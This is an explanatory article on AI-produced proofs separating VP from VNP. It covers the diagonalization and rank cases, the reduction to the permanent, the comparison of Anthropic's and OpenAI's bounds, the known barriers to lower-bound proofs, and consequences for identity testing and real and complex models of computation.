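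The diagonal polynomial must have a description short enough for VNP, which is easier to arrange in Valiant's setting than in Kannan's. Kannan had to show that an efficient test with a few quantifiers could identify the alphabetically first hard table, whereas membership in VNP only requires that a small circuit for g exist for each n, however long it takes to find.

The construction guarantees that the polynomial has no circuit below a certain size, but the compression produces a smaller one, which would be a contradiction. A lower bound for the diagonal polynomial also carries over to the permanent, because the permanent is VNP-complete outside characteristic 2.

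Since the Claude theorem covers both every field and approximating circuits, its diagonalization can't just enumerate circuits. Treating the constants as variables would handle both infinite fields and approximation. But over a finite field, a nonzero test polynomial can be 0 at every point (such as x² + x over the two-element field), so a test that works over the complex numbers might rule out nothing. Counting the circuits of a given size works there only for exact circuits, because the constants in approximating circuits may contain any power of ε. One remedy is to look for coefficients in a larger field containing the finite one. The hard polynomial might then have coefficients outside the original field, and the proof would have to eliminate them, for example by turning them into extra variables.

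## How do the two cases yield the bound for the permanent?

The Claude theorem gives a specific bound for the permanent and the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial, although one hard family in VNP would be enough to separate the classes. The proof therefore has to combine its two cases and carry the result over to both polynomials. In the argument below, the split into two cases and the method for each come from Fortnow's post in Computational Complexity, and the compression comes from Aaronson. The account of how each case uses the assumption of small circuits is a reconstruction.

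1. Assume that for some large m the m × m permanent has a circuit with at most S = 2^(c(log m)^(4/3)) gates.
2. By completeness, every VNP polynomial that is a projection of this permanent also has a circuit with at most S gates.
3. Use the variant of the asymptotic spectrum to split into two cases.
4. In the first case, a rank argument shows that one of the polynomials in Step 2 needs more than S gates, a contradiction.
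5. In the second case, compress the circuits from Step 2 to some smaller size S′.
6. Diagonalize to find a polynomial of the kind in Step 2 that has no circuit of size S′, again a contradiction.
7. Both cases are impossible, so every circuit for the permanent has more than S gates.

If the split is a single yes-or-no question about fixed objects, c could depend on how far apart those objects are. The proof would then show that c exists without giving its value.

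### From a hard polynomial to the permanent

Suppose that a polynomial hₙ in VNP needs more than 2^((log n)^(4/3)) gates and is a projection of the m × m permanent, where m = n^k. The permanent then needs at least as many gates as hₙ. Since log m = k·log n,

(log m)^(4/3) = k^(4/3)·(log n)^(4/3).

In terms of m, the bound is therefore 2^((log m)^(4/3)/k^(4/3)). Only the constant in the exponent changes, as in the earlier step from the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial to the permanent. With k = 8, the reduction divides the exponent by 16.

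At a particular size, that can still be a large loss. For n = 2^512, hₙ needs more than n^8 = 2^4096 gates. With k = 8, the matrix has m = 2^4096 rows, and the bound for its permanent is only m, which is weaker than the bound from counting inputs. The bound passes m³ once log m exceeds 48³ = 110,592.

This covers only matrices whose size m is exactly n^k, but the bound extends to the sizes in between. Adding a row and column that are zero except for a 1 where they meet on the diagonal leaves a matrix's permanent unchanged, so the number of gates needed never falls as m grows. The gaps between n^k and (n + 1)^k are too small to affect the form of the bound.

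The same argument works for the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial, possibly with a different k. To get the polynomial for n points from the one for n + 1, split one point into two. The first keeps the incoming arrows, the second keeps the outgoing ones, and a new arrow of weight 1 leads from the first to the second. Every Hamiltonian cycle on the n + 1 points must use that arrow, so these cycles correspond exactly to the ones on n points. In characteristic 2, this polynomial replaces the permanent.

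The reduction also works for approximating circuits. If a circuit outputs the permanent plus terms that contain ε, after the substitution it outputs hₙ plus terms that still contain ε.

### Why the reduction has to be so economical

A polynomial reduction costs only a constant, but a slightly larger one would ruin the result. Suppose the matrix needed n^(log n) rows instead of n^k. Then log m would be (log n)², and the lower bound would become

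2^((log n)^(4/3)) = 2^((log m)^(2/3)),

which is less than m. In general, if log m = (log n)^β, the exponent drops from 4/3 to 4/(3β), and the bound stays superpolynomial only if β is below 4/3.

Valiant's construction nearly runs into this problem, because it turns a formula into a matrix, while the definition of VNP allows circuits. Bürgisser recounts that Valiant's 1979 paper modeled computations by formulas from the start. The best general method for turning a circuit from a VP family into a formula gives a formula of size about n^(log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent, and that growth would destroy the bound.

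The sum in the definition of VNP avoids this cost. When one multiplies out a circuit, each term comes from choosing one of the two inputs at every + gate along the way. For x·(y + z), choosing y gives xy and choosing z gives xz. Extra 0/1 variables can record these choices, and the sum then runs over all possible records. For each record, a formula of polynomial size can check that the choices fit together and multiply the variables and constants they select. (This requires a circuit in which the two inputs of a × gate share no earlier gate. One can put any circuit from a VP family into that form with only polynomial growth.)

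The permanent can then absorb the sum, but the determinant apparently can't. *The Algebraic Cost of a Boolean Sum* (2025) attributes this difference to a property that the permanent has and the determinant lacks, which it identifies as the reason the completeness proof works only for the permanent. So the reduction is one place where the argument treats the two polynomials differently.

### Where the exponent 4/3 could come from

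The reduction to complete polynomials changes only the constant, so the exponent must come from the two cases or from how the proof balances them. Fortnow and Aaronson both state the exponent without deriving it. A made-up example shows how such an exponent can arise.

Write L for log m, and suppose the proof has an adjustable parameter r, such as the size of the power to which it raises its objects. Suppose also that the first case gives a lower bound of 2^(L·r) and the second gives 2^(L²/r²). Either case might be the true one, so the theorem can only promise the smaller of the two. For L = 4096, the exponents are:

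| r | First case, L·r | Second case, L²/r² | What the theorem can promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32,768 | 262,144 | 32,768 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| 32 | 131,072 | 16,384 | 16,384 |

The best choice of r makes the two cases give the same value. This happens at r = L^(1/3), where the bound is 2^(L^(4/3)). If the second case gave L²/r³ instead, the best r would be L^(1/4) and the exponent of L would be 5/4, as in OpenAI's theorem. If it gave L²/r, the exponent would be 3/2. Many other trade-offs lead to the same exponents, so these formulas are not a guess at what either paper does.

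Improving either case would improve the balanced bound, so it makes little sense to ask which one loses more. If the first case gave L·r² and the second stayed at L²/r², choosing a smaller r, L^(1/4), would again raise the exponent to 3/2.

If no parameter connects the cases, the weaker one determines the exponent. I suspect that would be the diagonalization case, since taking powers makes a fixed gap in a spectral measure grow exponentially.

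Compression could also weaken the bound if it relies on the assumed circuits for the permanent, much as the older argument about satisfiability relied on its assumed program, because the assumption is then used twice. If the assumed size is m³, this is harmless, because the permanent of a matrix with m³ rows has circuits of size m⁹, which is still a fixed power of m. But if the assumed size is 2^(L^(4/3)), the second use gives 2^(L^(16/9)), and at L = 4096 the exponent rises from 65,536 to about 2.6 million. If the assumed size were 2^(√m), the second use would give 2^(2^(√m/2)), far more than Ryser's formula needs for the original matrix. The assumption would then be too weak to contradict anything, so a proof of this type could only give a bound well below exponential.

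### OpenAI's proof

OpenAI published its proof 3 hours and 47 minutes after Anthropic, at 01:30 UTC on 24 November, when it was still 23 November in the United States. 新智元 reports that the author line names only OpenAI, which credits the result to an unnamed internal model. The two releases compare as follows:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for the m × m permanent | 2^(c(log m)^(4/3)) | 2^(c′(log m)^(5/4)) |
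| Length of the paper | 70 pages | 30 pages |
| Length of the Lean proof | about 73,000 lines | about 440,000 lines |

OpenAI's paper is less than half as long as Anthropic's, but its formal proof is six times as long. It has roughly 15,000 lines of Lean per page, compared with about 1,000 for Anthropic's. The shorter paper doesn't necessarily have the simpler proof. It may omit more details, or its Lean files may prove more background from scratch or spell out steps that a shorter formalization would leave to automation.

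Accounts differ on how similar the arguments are. 新智元 describes two different routes to the same conclusion, while Aaronson and 张 see the shared ideas mentioned earlier. Both could be right if the papers share the overall plan but carry out the compression differently, which could also explain the different exponents. It is unclear whether OpenAI's proof also uses the asymptotic spectrum, because Fortnow's post doesn't discuss OpenAI's paper.

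To see the gap between the bounds, take log m = 4096 and ignore the constants. Since 4096 is 16³ and also 8⁴, the two powers are

4096^(4/3) = 16⁴ = 65,536 and 4096^(5/4) = 8⁵ = 32,768.

Anthropic's bound is then 2^65,536, or m^16, and OpenAI's is 2^32,768, or m^8. One is the square of the other.

The constants could easily reverse this order, because the ratio of the two powers, (log m)^(1/12), grows extremely slowly. It is 2 at log m = 4096 and reaches 4 only when log m is about 16.8 million. If OpenAI's constant c′ were ten times Anthropic's c, OpenAI's bound would be larger until log m reached 10^12. Anthropic's theorem is stronger for large enough matrices, but the exponents alone don't determine how large they must be.

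The order of publication doesn't settle who found a proof first. According to 新智元, OpenAI dates its result to 6 November in its update log, without supporting evidence, and leaves the question of priority to the mathematical community in its README. In a news item on the Czech site Root.cz, *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, miho describes the proofs as independent. The Claude paper cites an OpenAI manuscript, but this is probably earlier work, since OpenAI's proof was not yet public.

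### Simpler or stronger proofs

Fortnow and Aaronson mention no simplified proof and no improvement on 4/3 in their first reactions. The further lower bounds that OpenAI released on 24 November concern other problems. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes one for matrix multiplication and one for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies. The Fourier bound is about N·(log N)^(1/2) linear gates for N data points, and a new algorithm matches it.

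The upper and lower bounds for those two problems now agree in their main exponents, but the bounds for the permanent are still very far apart. At m = 2^12 = 4096, the power (log m)^(4/3) is about 27, while the exponent in Ryser's formula is 4096. A better balance between the two cases might raise 4/3 to 3/2, but at this size the power would still be only about 42. Aaronson expects that understanding the new AI proofs could take years.

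## Why do the known barriers to lower bounds not stop this proof?

A barrier is a theorem that rules out a type of proof. The best-known barriers show why methods that worked on easier problems can't settle P versus NP. They concern Boolean circuits or ordinary programs, and the versions for arithmetic circuits either depend on an unproved assumption or cover a narrow class of methods. So no barrier ruled out a proof of VP ≠ VNP, but each one limits the methods such a proof can use.

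### Natural proofs

In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich noticed that most lower bounds for Boolean circuits prove more than they need to. Such a proof typically finds a property that every function with small circuits has, and then shows that one particular function lacks it. Forbes, Shpilka and Volk (2017), in *Succinct Hitting Sets and Barriers to Proving Algebraic Circuits Lower Bounds*, list three conditions that make a property natural. A function of n inputs has a table of N = 2ⁿ outputs, and the property has to be:

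- useful: every function with circuits of polynomial size has it
- large: a random function lacks it with probability at least 1/N^c, for some fixed c
- constructive: given the whole table, one can check it in a number of steps polynomial in N

The lower-bound proofs for constant-depth circuits easily meet the last two conditions. They use the fact that a function with a small circuit of this kind becomes constant when most of its inputs are fixed in a suitable way. For 20 inputs, there are about 635 million ways to fix 14 of them, which is less than N^1.5, so trying them all counts as efficient. The probability that any of them makes a random function constant is below one in ten billion.

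Razborov and Rudich showed that a property that is natural in this sense would break cryptography. A pseudorandom function can be computed efficiently with a secret key, but nobody without the key can efficiently tell it from a random function. It has a small circuit for every key, so it has the property, while random functions often lack it. Checking the property therefore tells the two apart in about 2^(cn) steps. Cryptographers believe that some pseudorandom functions with a key of λ bits resist attacks of up to 2^(λ^δ) steps, for some δ > 0. If δ is 1/2, a key of n⁴ bits resists attacks of up to 2^(n²) steps, far more than the check needs. So if such functions exist, no natural property is useful against all circuits of polynomial size.

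(AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Aaronson mentions. That hypothesis says that satisfiability with n variables takes at least 2^(δn) steps for some δ > 0. The barrier survives its failure, at least for now, because 2^(λ^δ) is a much weaker requirement when δ is small.)

Aaronson expects diagonalization to get the new proofs past this barrier, and Kannan's theorem shows why. Its proof ends with one hard function, and one could try to extract a natural property from it in two ways. The first property is being different from that function. This is useful, but it isn't large, because only one of the 2^N functions lacks it. The second property is having a small circuit. Almost every function lacks this, but the obvious way to check for it is to try every small circuit. For 20 inputs and 400 gates, there may be nearly 2⁷⁶⁰⁶ such circuits,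 far more than N, which is only 2²⁰.

Other results have avoided the barriers in similar ways. Ryan Williams separated NEXP, the exponential-time version of NP, from a class of constant-depth circuits by combining circuit methods with arguments about programs. Forbes and colleagues also cite his theorem that some lower bounds, such as those for NEXP, are equivalent to the existence of a property that is useful and constructive but need not be large.

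### Algebraic natural proofs

Razborov and Rudich's theorem is about Boolean functions, so it does not apply to the permanent, which is a polynomial. In 2017, Forbes, Shpilka and Volk worked out an algebraic version, and Grochow, Kumar and colleagues did so independently in *Towards an algebraic natural proofs barrier via polynomial identity testing*. In this version, the test is a polynomial T whose variables are the coefficients of the polynomial being tested.

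A familiar example is T = b² − 4ac for polynomials ax² + bxy + cy². The square of px + qy has a = p², b = 2pq and c = q², so T is 0. For xy, T is 1, so xy is not the square of a linear form.

An algebraic natural proof needs a polynomial T that is 0 for every polynomial with small circuits, is nonzero for the hard one, and has a circuit of size polynomial in N, now the number of coefficients. Largeness is automatic, because a nonzero polynomial is nonzero at almost every point. The circuit for T can be very large. Polynomials of degree 10 in 100 variables have about 43 trillion coefficients, and the number of gates can be any fixed power of that. The usual rank arguments fit this description, since their tests are determinants of parts of the matrix M(f), which Berkowitz's circuits compute.

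Both papers reduce the barrier to a question about hitting sets. A hitting set for a class of polynomials is a set of points such that every nonzero polynomial in the class is nonzero at one or more of them. If the coefficient lists of polynomials with small circuits form a hitting set for the permitted tests, then every nonzero test is nonzero at one of those lists, so it can't be used to prove a lower bound. If they don't form a hitting set, some nonzero permitted test is 0 at all of them. The barrier therefore exists exactly when these "succinct" hitting sets exist, and nobody has proved that they do.

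In the Boolean case, cryptography gives good reason to believe the corresponding assumption. Forbes and colleagues point out that arithmetic circuits may be too weak for cryptography, in which case there would be no barrier. But they also constructed succinct hitting sets against several restricted classes of tests, which was the first evidence for a barrier.

Later results are mixed on whether the barrier applies. In 2020 Prerona Chatterjee, Mrinal Kumar, C. Ramya, Ramprasad Saptharishi and Anamay Tengse found efficient tests that are 0 for every polynomial in VP with small integer coefficients, but not for all polynomials with such coefficients. The permanent's coefficients are 0 and 1, so the barrier might not apply to lower bounds for the permanent. Four of the five then proved that if the permanent needs circuits of exponential size, no efficient test is 0 on all of VNP. This is not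 a barrier to proving Valiant's conjecture, because the test for that only has to be 0 on VP. The Claude theorem also doesn't prove the assumption, because its bound is far below exponential.

In October 2026, Garlík and colleagues wrote that it was still open whether any compelling algebraic hardness assumption rules out natural proofs against general circuits. *Arithmetic circuit lower bounds from sumset expansion* (2026) suggests that its methods might help to construct succinct hitting sets, which would settle the question.

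If the barrier exists, singling out one object isn't enough to get past it, because largeness is automatic. The Claude theorem implies that a useful and large test exists. Over the complex numbers, if circuits of a given size can't approximate a polynomial, then that polynomial fails some test that every polynomial with circuits of that size passes. The theorem rules out small circuits that approximate the permanent, so there is a test T that is 0 for every polynomial with small circuits and nonzero for the permanent. But the theorem doesn't bound the size of a circuit for T. If succinct hitting sets exist, T has no circuit of size polynomial in N, and the proof gets past the barrier by showing that the permanent is hard without providing an efficient test for hardness.

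The dimension count used for diagonalization likewise shows that a test polynomial exists but gives no efficient way to compute it.

### Limits of rank methods

Some limits on rank arguments have been proved without any assumptions. Grochow and colleagues cite one that Efremenko, Landsberg, Schenck and Weyman proved for the method of shifted partial derivatives, which extends Nisan and Wigderson's method. Shifted partial derivatives can't prove a lower bound of higher order than Mignon and Ressayre's on the size of the determinant needed to express the permanent.

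In 2018 Klim Efremenko, Ankit Garg, Rafael Oliveira and Avi Wigderson found a limit on every argument of the standard pattern. For a tensor of order 3 with n variables in each group, no linear rule for turning tensors into matrices can prove a lower bound on rank above 8n. A typical tensor has rank about n²/3. When n = 100, that is more than 3,300, but a rank argument can't prove a bound above 800.

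Suppose the rule gives every product of three linear forms, one from each group, a matrix of rank at most r.

1. Pick a product p whose matrix has the highest rank that occurs, say exactly r. After a suitable change of rows and columns, this matrix has r ones at the start of its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
2. Change the three forms of p slightly. Divide the new matrix into an r × r block A at the top left, a block B to its right, a block C below it, and a block D in the remaining corner. Since the rank is still at most r, D has to equal C·A⁻¹·B.
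3. B and C are both 0 at p. So when one expands the equation, each term that involves changes to all three forms contains a B or a C that depends on the change to only one form. That form has n coefficients, so adding up all terms of one kind over a whole tensor gives rank at most n·r. There are six kinds, because the block can be B or C and the form can be any of the three.
4. The first r rows and columns add at most 2r. So the matrix of any tensor has rank at most 6nr + 2r, which is no more than 8nr, and dividing by r gives the limit of 8n.

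For tensors of order d, the limit is n^⌊d/2⌋ times a factor that depends only on d. The same limit applies to sums of dth powers of linear forms.

OpenAI's lower bound for matrix multiplication is higher than such arguments can prove. The tensor for multiplying matrices of size 2^k has 4^k variables in each group, so a rank argument gives a bound of at most 8·4^k, or 2^(2k+3). An exponent of 2.25 means the tensor's rank is at least 2^(2.25k), which is larger once k exceeds 12. At k = 20, a rank argument gives at most 2⁴³, while OpenAI's bound is 2⁴⁵. The proof of that bound must therefore use something other than rank in the standard pattern.

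For the m × m permanent, a tensor of order m, this limit is much less restrictive, because m to the power m/2 grows much faster than any polynomial in m. The harder problem remained converting circuits into sums of simple blocks. In May 2025, *Algebraic Pseudorandomness in VNC⁰* still called it unclear whether rank methods would soon give lower bounds even for formulas.

A rank argument normally has to work for the hard polynomial without any further assumption. The Claude proof uses rank in only one case, so the argument has to work only under the assumption that defines that case. If the reading based on Strassen's duality theorem is right, this assumption supplies the gap that the rank argument needs, and the diagonalization covers the case with no gap.

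### Relativization and algebrization

Diagonalization was the obvious way to attack P versus NP until 1975, when Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that it can't be enough by itself. They gave programs access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about some fixed set in one step. A proof relativizes if it still works when every program has the same oracle. Proofs by simulation and diagonalization usually relativize, because a program that simulates another can pass the other's questions on to the oracle.

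Baker, Gill and Solovay found one oracle with which P equals NP and another with which P differs from NP. The first answers questions so general that guessing no longer adds anything, such as who wins a board game with perfect play. The second contains at most one string of each length, and the problem is to decide whether it contains one of a given length. An NP program can guess the string and check it with one question. An ordinary program that asks 30³ = 27,000 questions about strings of 30 bits leaves almost all of the roughly one billion possibilities unchecked. No relativizing proof can settle P versus NP, because it would have to hold with both oracles, and they give opposite answers.

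By the 1990s complexity theorists had found proofs that don't relativize. Many of them replace a logical formula with a polynomial and evaluate it at numbers other than 0 and 1. Aaronson and Wigderson, in *Algebrization*, mention a result that gets past both relativization and natural proofs. It shows that PP, a class of problems related to counting, does not have linear-size circuits. They then identify a third barrier that limits such methods too.

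In Aaronson and Wigderson's version, the simulating program gets both the oracle and a low-degree polynomial that extends it. For example, suppose the oracle answers 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. The polynomial x + y − 2xy gives the same answers on bits but is also defined on other numbers. At x = 3 and y = 5, its value is −22, which equals 6 modulo 7. Aaronson and Wigderson showed that the known proofs based on polynomials still work with this extra access, and that proofs of this kind can't settle P versus NP.

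These theorems are about programs and don't apply directly to VP and VNP, but one can set up an algebraic counterpart. *A note on VNP-completeness and border complexity* (2021) describes circuits with an extra kind of gate, introduced by Bürgisser, that evaluates a fixed polynomial g in one step. With such gates, VP and VNP each have a version relative to g.

For a suitable family g, VP and VNP become equal when circuits may also use g gates. The polynomial gₙ is the sum, over all 0/1 values of n variables, of the output of a general circuit of size n whose wiring depends on additional variables. This circuit may also use earlier members of the family, but only those with at most n inputs, so the number of variables grows only polynomially. Every sum in VNP with g gates is then the value of a single, larger g gate. A proof of VP ≠ VNP therefore has to use some fact about addition and multiplication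 that fails when circuits may also use g.

Aaronson suspected that there was an explanation for how the new proofs get past an algebraic relativization barrier, but he didn't yet know what it was. A reader of his post asked whether such a barrier exists at all. Fortnow's post doesn't discuss this.

The proof plausibly stops relativizing at the rank argument. Any bound on the rank that a small circuit can produce depends on what + and × gates do, and a single g gate can produce a polynomial of very high rank. The proof might also stop relativizing at the compression, if that step rearranges the gates of a circuit. The conversion of VP circuits to depth (log n)² rearranges gates, and it relies on the rules of addition and multiplication at every step.

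### Geometric Complexity Theory

In 2001, Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni proposed Geometric Complexity Theory (GCT), a long-term approach to P versus NP that uses algebraic geometry and representation theory, the study of symmetry through linear algebra. Bürgisser credits Strassen with first pointing out that algebraic geometry could be a framework for the main problems of algebraic complexity, so GCT and the Claude proof both build on Strassen's ideas.

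GCT's first target was the permanent and the determinant, which have very different symmetries. Multiplying a matrix on the left and right by matrices whose determinants have product 1 leaves its determinant unchanged. Such left and right multiplication generally preserves the permanent only if it just reorders the rows and columns or rescales them by factors whose product is 1. For 3 × 3 matrices, the continuous symmetries have 16 free parameters for the determinant and 4 for the permanent.

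The plan is to show that linear substitutions can't turn the M × M determinant into the m × m permanent, even in the limit, unless M is very large. (The permanent has lower degree, so one first multiplies it by a power of an extra variable.) If such a substitution existed, every polynomial obtainable from the permanent would also be obtainable from the determinant. One can then use representation theory to compare the two sets of polynomials.

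A small example illustrates the idea, with x² in place of the determinant and xy in place of the permanent. Linear substitutions turn x² only into squares of linear forms, and limits of these are also squares. For a polynomial ax² + bxy + cy², the products a², ab, ac, b², bc and c² span a six-dimensional space. Under linear substitutions of x and y, this space splits into a five-dimensional piece and a one-dimensional piece that consists of the multiples of b² − 4ac. Since b² − 4ac is 0 on every square but 1 on xy, xy is not a limit of squares.

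There are infinitely many types of pieces for the determinant and the permanent, and a type can occur several times. If the substitution exists, no type can occur more often for the permanent than for the determinant. A type that occurs more often for the permanent is called a multiplicity obstruction, and it proves that M is too small. Mulmuley and Sohoni hoped for a simpler kind, an occurrence obstruction, which is a type that occurs for the permanent but not for the determinant. To find one, it is enough to show that one multiplicity is 0 and the other isn't, without calculating the nonzero one.

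In 2016 Peter Bürgisser, Christian Ikenmeyer and Greta Panova proved that this simpler plan fails. Once M is at least m^25, every type that occurs for the permanent also occurs for the determinant. Occurrence obstructions therefore can't show that M must grow faster than m^25, but separating VP from VNP requires growth faster than every fixed power. Multiplicity obstructions remained possible, but they are much harder to find.

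The Claude proof reaches GCT's first target without such obstructions and with essentially no algebraic geometry. Aaronson describes both companies' proofs as a more direct route. The Claude theorem also covers approximating circuits, so it gives the form of the result that Mulmuley and Sohoni wanted, which includes limits of substitutions.

Fortnow, in Computational Complexity, could not say what the result means for the future of GCT. The result does not affect the program's larger goal of settling P versus NP. GCT would also give a different kind of explanation for the permanent's hardness. Forbes and colleagues contrast their framework's emphasis on easily computed tests with GCT's emphasis on symmetry. The Claude theorem shows that the permanent lies outside the set of polynomials obtainable from a determinant of polynomial size, but two sets can differ in this way without a difference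 in multiplicities that reveals it. So it remains open whether the multiplicity obstructions that GCT looks for exist.

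## What follows from the theorem, and what does it leave open about P versus NP?

### The permanent as a determinant

Valiant originally asked how large a determinant has to be to express the permanent. For 2 × 2 matrices, changing one sign is enough, because the permanent ad + bc is the determinant of the matrix with rows a, −b and c, d. Changing signs doesn't work for larger matrices, but using a bigger determinant does if its entries can be affine expressions, which are sums of constants and constant multiples of variables.

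Suppose the m × m permanent is the determinant of an M × M matrix with affine entries. This gives a circuit for the permanent, and the Claude theorem then bounds M from below:

1. Each entry takes at most 2m² gates, so all the entries together take at most 2m²M².
2. Berkowitz's method computes the determinant from the entries with at most K·M⁴ gates, for some constant K.
3. The determinant has degree at most M and the permanent has degree m, so M is at least m. The whole circuit therefore has at most (K + 2)M⁴ gates.
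4. By the theorem, this number exceeds 2^(c(log m)^(4/3)) for large m. Taking fourth roots, M is greater than a constant times 2^((c/4)(log m)^(4/3)).

Aaronson lists this as an immediate consequence of the proof. Mignon and Ressayre's older bound of m²/2 is better for small matrices. If c were 1, the new bound would overtake it only at about m = 2^512.

The best general construction comes from Bruno Grenet, who showed in 2011 that M = 2^m − 1 is always enough. His construction has a point for every set of columns. An arrow of weight x(i,j) runs from each set of i − 1 columns to each set that adds one more column j. A path from the empty set to the full set picks a different column for each row, so the paths correspond to the terms of the permanent. The construction then merges the empty set with the full set and gives every other point a loop of weight 1. Any way of covering the points with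 separate cycles consists of one such path, closed up at the merged point, and the loops at all the points it misses. All these coverings have the same sign in the determinant, so the determinant is the permanent or its negative. If it is the negative, changing the signs in one row corrects it.

Grenet's construction expresses the 3 × 3 permanent as a 7 × 7 determinant. For the 10 × 10 permanent, his matrix has 1,023 rows, while Mignon and Ressayre's lower bound shows only that at least 50 are needed.

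### Testing identities without randomness

A lower bound can also help construct algorithms. Identity testing is the problem of deciding whether a given circuit computes the zero polynomial. Multiplying everything out may produce exponentially many terms, so the usual method is to evaluate the circuit at a random point. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, if each variable takes one of s values at random, a nonzero polynomial of degree d evaluates to 0 with probability at most d/s. With degree 100 and 10,000 values, one test is wrong at most 1 percent of the time, and five independent tests are all wrong at most once in ten billion times.

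Kabanets and Impagliazzo showed in 2004 that a hard polynomial can replace the random choices. Take a circuit in characteristic 0 whose size, degree and number of variables are all at most n. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a number k much smaller than n and introduce a pool of about k⁴ new variables. For each old variable xᵢ, select k² variables from the pool, so that no two selections share more than about log n of them.
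2. Replace each xᵢ with the k × k permanent of its selection.
3. Suppose this turned a nonzero polynomial into 0. Consider the first replacement that did so. Just before it, the polynomial was nonzero, but it becomes 0 when xᵢ equals the permanent, so xᵢ minus the permanent is a factor.
4. Fix all variables outside this selection, apart from xᵢ, at suitable constants. The permanents already inserted now depend on only about log n variables each, so they have small circuits. By a theorem of Erich Kaltofen, factors of a low-degree polynomial with a small circuit have small circuits too. The k × k permanent would then have a circuit with at most n^a gates, for some fixed a.
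5. Choose k large enough for the Claude theorem to rule this out. The new polynomial is then nonzero whenever the old one was, and one can test it at every point of a grid, because it has so few variables.

The last step requires c(log k)^(4/3) to exceed a·log n, so k is about 2^((log n)^(3/4)), ignoring constants. The grid has about 2^(k⁴·log n) points. Since k grows more slowly than n^δ for every δ > 0, the running time is below 2^(n^δ) for every δ > 0 once n is large enough.

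This gives a subexponential-time deterministic identity test for all low-degree circuits. The lower bound of Limaye, Srinivasan and Tavenas had already given such a test for constant-depth circuits in 2021. Even with an exponential lower bound for the permanent, this method would still take n^(polylog n) steps, where polylog n is a power of log n. For a polynomial-time test, *Computational Complexity* still cites the randomized method.

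### Computing with real numbers

P and NP have counterparts for machines that work with exact real numbers. *Beyond the Existential Theory of the Reals* (2022) summarizes the model of Lenore Blum, Mike Shub and Steve Smale, in which a machine can add, multiply or compare two real numbers in one step. P_R contains the problems these machines can solve in polynomial time. NP_R contains the problems they can solve in polynomial time if they may also guess real numbers and check them. One of the hardest problems in NP_R is deciding whether a polynomial of degree at most 4 has a real zero.

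A larger class, PAR_R, contains the problems that exponentially many processors can solve in polynomial time. According to *VPSPACE and a Transfer Theorem over the Reals*, it is roughly the analogue of PSPACE, the class of problems that ordinary computers can solve with polynomial memory. PAR_R lies between NP_R and EXP_R, the exponential-time class. Researchers already knew that NP_R and EXP_R differ, as *A Theory of Complexity, Condition and Roundoff* (2014) notes.

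The permanent now separates NP_R from PAR_R. The proof, mostly written by AI and formalized in Lean, is in samueleverett01's GitHub repository *bss-permanent-separations*. It also separates PAR_R from two other classes, including the real counterpart of the polynomial hierarchy's second level.

The weaker statement P_R ≠ PAR_R shows how a bound on circuits can lead to such a result:

1. Suppose a machine in P_R could decide whether a number y is the permanent of a real matrix A. For each matrix size, its comparisons can turn out in only finitely many ways.
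2. The inputs with y = per(A) form a surface in the space of all inputs. One of these patterns of comparisons accepts a whole patch of the surface. It must include a test f = 0 for some nonzero polynomial f, because otherwise the machine would also accept nearby inputs off the surface.
3. Since f is 0 on the patch, it is a multiple of y − per(A).
4. The machine computes f in polynomially many steps, though f may have exponential degree. Bürgisser proved in 2004 that a low-degree factor of such a polynomial has approximating circuits of polynomial size.
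5. The permanent would then have them too, which contradicts the Claude theorem.

With 2^m processors, however, the problem is easy. Each processor computes one product in Ryser's formula, and they add the results in pairs. So the problem is in PAR_R but not in P_R. Step 5 needs a lower bound that covers approximating circuits, because f may contain the factor y − per(A) exponentially many times. For NP_R, one also has to handle guessed numbers that may depend on the matrix in complicated ways.

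*VPSPACE and a Transfer Theorem over the Reals* showed that separating P_R from PAR_R requires a family of polynomials that is hard to evaluate, from a class larger than VNP. It suggested that finding such a family would be easier than proving the permanent hard, which is the opposite of the order in which the results came.

### The complex version of P versus NP

Machines that compute over the complex numbers can test whether two numbers are equal but not which is larger, since the complex numbers have no natural order. For these machines, P_C equals NP_C exactly when one can decide in polynomial time whether a system of polynomial equations has a complex solution, a problem called Hilbert's Nullstellensatz. Koiran and Perifel (2007), in *VPSPACE and a transfer theorem over the complex field*, proved that the two classes can differ only if some polynomials are hard to evaluate even though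 their coefficients can be computed with polynomial memory. The Claude theorem shows that the permanent is such a polynomial, so this necessary condition holds.

In *Intractability of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz implies algebraic hardness of permanent*, dated a month before the proof, Bürgisser (2026) conjectured that if VNP over the complex numbers contains families without polynomial-size approximating circuits, then P_C and NP_C differ even when each input size may have its own circuit. The Claude theorem shows that VNP does contain such families, so a proof of the conjecture would now separate P_C from NP_C. Smale ranks P_C versus NP_C with P versus NP among the most important open problems in mathematics.

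The conjecture involves the resultant, a polynomial in the coefficients of a system of equations that is 0 exactly when the system has a solution other than all zeros. For the two equations ax² + bxy + cy² = 0 and dx² + exy + fy² = 0, it is

(af − cd)² − (ae − bd)(bf − ce).

Bürgisser reports a recent theorem that if the resultants of systems of quadratic equations had polynomial-size circuits, VP would equal VNP over the complex numbers. Since the classes differ, these resultants have no such circuits.

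Getting from there to P_C ≠ NP_C requires showing that every nonzero multiple of the resultant is hard, not just the resultant itself. As in Steps 2 and 3 above, this is because a machine that decides whether a system has a solution must test some multiple of the resultant. Bürgisser thinks approximating circuits will probably play a role here. Among the open versions of P versus NP, P_C ≠ NP_C now seems closest to a proof.

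### Quasi-polynomial circuits

A function of m is quasi-polynomial if it is at most 2^((log m)^k) for some fixed k and all large m. Polynomials are the case k = 1, up to a constant in the exponent. With k = 2, the expression grows faster than every polynomial. The Claude bound is the case k = 4/3, so it does not rule out circuits of size 2^((log m)^2).

Such circuits would make a big practical difference. For a 100 × 100 matrix, 2^((log m)²) is about 19 trillion operations, which a large computer can manage, while the main factor in Ryser's formula is 2^100, or about 10^30.

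The same question is open for all of VNP, because reductions to the permanent increase the size only polynomially. It is also open whether the permanent can be written as a determinant of quasi-polynomial size. This is equivalent to the permanent having quasi-polynomial circuits, because any low-degree polynomial with such circuits, including any family in VP, can be written as a determinant of quasi-polynomial size.

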